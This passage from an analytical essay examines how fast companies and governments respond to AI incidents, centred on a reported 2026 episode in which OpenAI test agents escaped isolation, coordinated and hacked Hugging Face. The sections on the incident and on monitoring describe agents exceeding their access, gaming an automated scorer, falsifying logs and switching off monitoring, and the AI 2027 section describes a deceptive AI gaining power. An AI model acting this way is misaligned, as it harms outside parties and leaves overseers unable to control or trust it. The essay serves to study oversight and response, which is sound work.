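Outsiders may also notice the change late. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's internal models.

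## Evidence on how quickly people respond

The case for fearing a middling takeoff depends on the takeoff being shorter than people's response time. Nobody has had to respond to a takeoff yet, but an unusually full record of dates from one AI incident in 2026 shows how long each step of the response took at the company responsible and in government.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, began working together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted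 about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

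The first sign in the timeline of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for help. By late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

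In early July, engineers fixed the faults they knew about, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert, traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

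OpenAI started shutting the tests down 54 days after the agents first reached the internet. Most of that time passed before the company recognised the problem, after which it acted the same day. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, so people could have responded in time.

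### From shutdown to new rules

OpenAI changed its own practices within weeks. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, and the monitors had rated the alert serious enough, the attack on Hugging Face might never have happened.

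The independent report came out on 26 August. Its three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR says an investigation covering root causes and remedies could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

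The federal government was already working on AI oversight before the break-in. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give officials early access to their models, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The White House met the leading companies again on 4 August to discuss a framework for reviewing models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that those talks followed several incidents in which models seemed to go rogue.

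On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures rather than a single one. The signatories did not agree on dates for carrying it out until 3 December. They are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

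California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and wants a judge to make it change its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

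Calendar time understates these delays because AI kept improving in the meantime. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table shows how much they would grow during each delay at that rate.

| Event | Date | Days since OpenAI began stopping the tests | Growth in time horizon |
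|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses its agents' role | 21 July 2026 | 2 | 1.01 times |
| OpenAI describes its new training rules | 18 August | 30 | 1.2 times |
| Independent report | 26 August | 38 | 1.3 times |
| White House accord | 29 September | 72 | 1.6 times |
| California sues | 16 November | 120 | 2.1 times |
| Deadline for safety teams and auditors | 31 December | 165 | 2.8 times |
| Deadline for minimum standards | 31 January 2027 | 196 | 3.5 times |

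Minimum standards are due about six and a half months after OpenAI shut the tests down. Horizons would double about 1.8 times in that period, so an eight-hour horizon would grow to 28 hours. If horizons doubled twice as fast, as they might in a takeoff, it would grow to about 95 hours. Rules written with July's agents in mind will therefore govern considerably more capable ones, though the danger doesn't grow in exact proportion to the horizon.

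The later dates measure how long people took to begin a response, since a lawsuit can run for years and an auditor has to be hired before it can find anything. They may also overstate how slow people would be in a worse emergency, because nobody died at Hugging Face. When a new coronavirus began killing people in early 2020, many governments ordered their populations to stay at home less than three months after the first reports. An AI incident with visible deaths might produce a similar reaction if people could tell what caused the deaths.

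### Withholding a model

Companies can respond faster when the decision is theirs alone. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). After testing the model, OpenAI could cancel the launch without a treaty, a law or a rival's consent.

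A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The company may have used the extra weeks to correct the faults, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed the tests without removing the cause of the faults. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which happened, and only correcting the faults would be evidence that a few weeks is long enough.

Withholding a model from customers also does little to slow a takeoff if its developer keeps using it for AI research. Pausing training does more. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra models because of their hacking abilities, possibly the first time a leading company had held back one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but rolled back that commitment in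 February 2026. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the August pause, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that nothing guarantees that either company will give itself enough time. A company with a competitor a month or two behind can pause for two weeks and keep its lead, but it may lose that lead if it pauses for six months.

### A law that took four years

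The European Union's AI Act took much longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. At the seven-month doubling time typical of that period, horizons grew about 160-fold between the proposal and August 2025.

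The Act wasn't an emergency measure, and 27 countries had to agree on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about nineteen months after the proposal, and negotiators included rules for general-purpose models in the final law that the original draft lacked. Even so, a government that started on a similar law only once takeoff began would finish after almost any middling takeoff was over.

Response time therefore depends on the kind of response. In the cases above, a company needed hours to stop a test it knew was dangerous, weeks to change its training rules, and months to agree on voluntary standards with its competitors and the government, while a binding law took years. A one-year takeoff leaves time for all of these except the law, and this supports the view that useful protection builds up gradually. A three-day takeoff leaves time only to stop a test, and only if somebody recognises the danger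 at once.

The start date of a response may matter as much as its length. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, half the gain in ability comes in the last three months. A response lasting six and a half months would be complete long before those three months if it began in month one, but would not be complete until after takeoff ended if it began in month twelve.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger. OpenAI used the term for the July break-in. The company's changes are good evidence that such incidents can lead to action. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's investigation also began after the attack. The federal accord is weaker evidence because officials were already negotiating with the companies.

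But people had missed or tolerated earlier warnings. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Basu notes that the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If both accounts are right, OpenAI mostly learned from small incidents that it could survive them. It changed what it did only in response to an attack on another company, which had its own reasons to publicise the attack.

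People respond to warnings faster when a remedy is already prepared. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the American drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling when doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, and President Kennedy signed a much stricter drug law eleven months later. Without two years of hearings and a draft bill, Congress would probably have taken longer. OpenAI says it will now press for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop. If governments had such standards ready, they could apply them after the next incident instead of having to negotiate them first.

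A takeoff would also need to contain a warning shot early enough to be useful. Suppose that incidents serious enough to prompt a response happen twice a year on average, at random, and that the response takes six and a half months. The chance that at least one comes in time for people to finish responding before takeoff ends is

P = 1 − e^(−(T − 6.5)/6)

for a takeoff of T months, and zero if T is below 6.5. That gives 22% for an eight-month takeoff, 60% for a one-year takeoff and 95% for a two-year one. The rate is invented, and capable AIs may cause more incidents as takeoff goes on. But the example shows how much the middling range can vary. The shortest middling takeoffs would get no more benefit from warning shots than a three-day one, and the longest would get nearly all of it. In no case does the three-day takeoff do better.

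Warnings could also stop coming. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in July reasoned openly about what they were doing and left tens of thousands of messages. An AI that knew it would lose by acting early, and could hide its intentions, would leave people much less to learn from. On that view, the response has to start with the incidents that have already happened, however long takeoff lasts.

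### Two endings of *AI 2027*

Because there are so few real cases, forecasters have also invented detailed ones. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. Its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In October somebody leaks their findings to The New York Times, the public is furious, and the story divides after a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

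| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 running after quick fixes that remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. | The committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers catch it lying and shut it down, and outside experts join the safety work. |
| December 2027 | The successor, Agent-5, is superintelligent and wins the trust of the people meant to oversee it. | The company is rebuilding from older models whose reasoning people can read. |
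| 2028 | Officials give the AI more and more authority, partly for fear of China. | A safer AI is far beyond human experts by April, and the US and China make a deal in July. |
| 2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone. | People are alive and rich, though a small group holds enormous power. |

Takeoff is middling in both endings. Going from the superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes about nine months in the race, which ends in extinction, and about thirteen in the slowdown, which ends in survival, a difference of only four months. In the slowdown, people have to act quickly because Agent-4 makes a year of ordinary progress in each week it keeps working while the committee deliberates. The committee decides within weeks of the leak, and officials can move that fast only because they already have people inside the company and the power to stop it.

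None of this is evidence that four months would be enough, because the writers chose what Agent-4 wanted, whether researchers would catch it, and how the committee voted. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point. The scenario is more useful for showing that a fast response depends on an informant, tests that can catch a deceptive AI, and somebody with the authority to switch it off.

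The AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that AI had progressed at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. The gap has since narrowed on at least one measure. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast from January 2027. If half of all progress normally comes from algorithms, METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold overall speedup at Anthropic implies that algorithms were improving about 2.4 times as fast as normal, which is close to the scenario's schedule. *AI 2040*, the project's later plan, nevertheless assumes that superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes.

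People's responses have differed more from the scenario. OpenAI disclosed its own agents' misbehaviour two days after finding it, without waiting for a leak. But the government has nothing like the fictional committee. An official who wanted to stop a particular model in December 2026 could appeal to a voluntary accord, but the companies had not yet hired its auditors.

### War games

Role-playing games let people other than the writers make the decisions. The longest-running series is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies while facilitators work out the consequences of their moves. In an early paper on the game, Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox reported more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over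 four years.

Players often negotiated international agreements, but the agreements were hard to maintain. Races between the teams were destabilising, stolen AI could change which team was ahead, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. Good outcomes generally required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. These results fit the argument that rivalry is the main danger of a middling takeoff, but they also give some support to the hope that a crisis can get rivals to negotiate.

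The games can't measure response time, however, because the rules determine it. If a turn represents a year and lasts half an hour, a treaty negotiated in that turn takes half an hour. Players also know that something dramatic is coming, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff in June had no such hint. The findings are patterns that facilitators noticed, so they don't show how often a given speed leads to a given outcome.

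A direct test would have similar groups play the same game with takeoffs of different lengths. If 60% of eight-month takeoffs ended in catastrophe and 40% of three-day ones did, researchers would need about 95 games at each speed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 190, is more than four times the number of games Intelligence Rising's facilitators drew on. *AI 2027* isn't an independent check on the games, since its writers ran about 25 exercises of their own while preparing it.

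### Using AI to respond faster

AI might help people respond faster than they could on their own. OpenAI's new monitoring system has small detectors that run on every token a model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of something worrying coming to light, and eventually to have the system shut down severe cases automatically. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

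AI can shorten investigations too. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Three people reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about seven weeks to read them all. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by purpose and reconstructed the attack during a six-day visit, using automated classifiers and unusually generous access to OpenAI's systems. Some of their classifications were unreliable.

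This kind of help depends on records that the AI under investigation hasn't altered. In July, agents researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, hoping to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts that investigators checked contained a successful falsification, all of them small. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A more capable AI might tamper with logs and monitoring thoroughly, and it would have more reason to if it knew another AI was checking its work. During takeoff, the AIs best able to catch it would often be closely related to it.

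Faster detection also does not speed up the slowest part of the response. About 250 days separate the agents' first unauthorised internet access in May from the accord's final deadline in January. Perfect monitoring would have saved 54 of those days, though it might also have prevented the break-in and removed some of the pressure for rules. The remaining days went on investigating, negotiating and preparing to comply. After signing a one-page accord, six companies and the White House took another 65 days to settle its deadlines. An AI could have drafted a timetable in seconds, but each side would still have had to decide whether to accept it.
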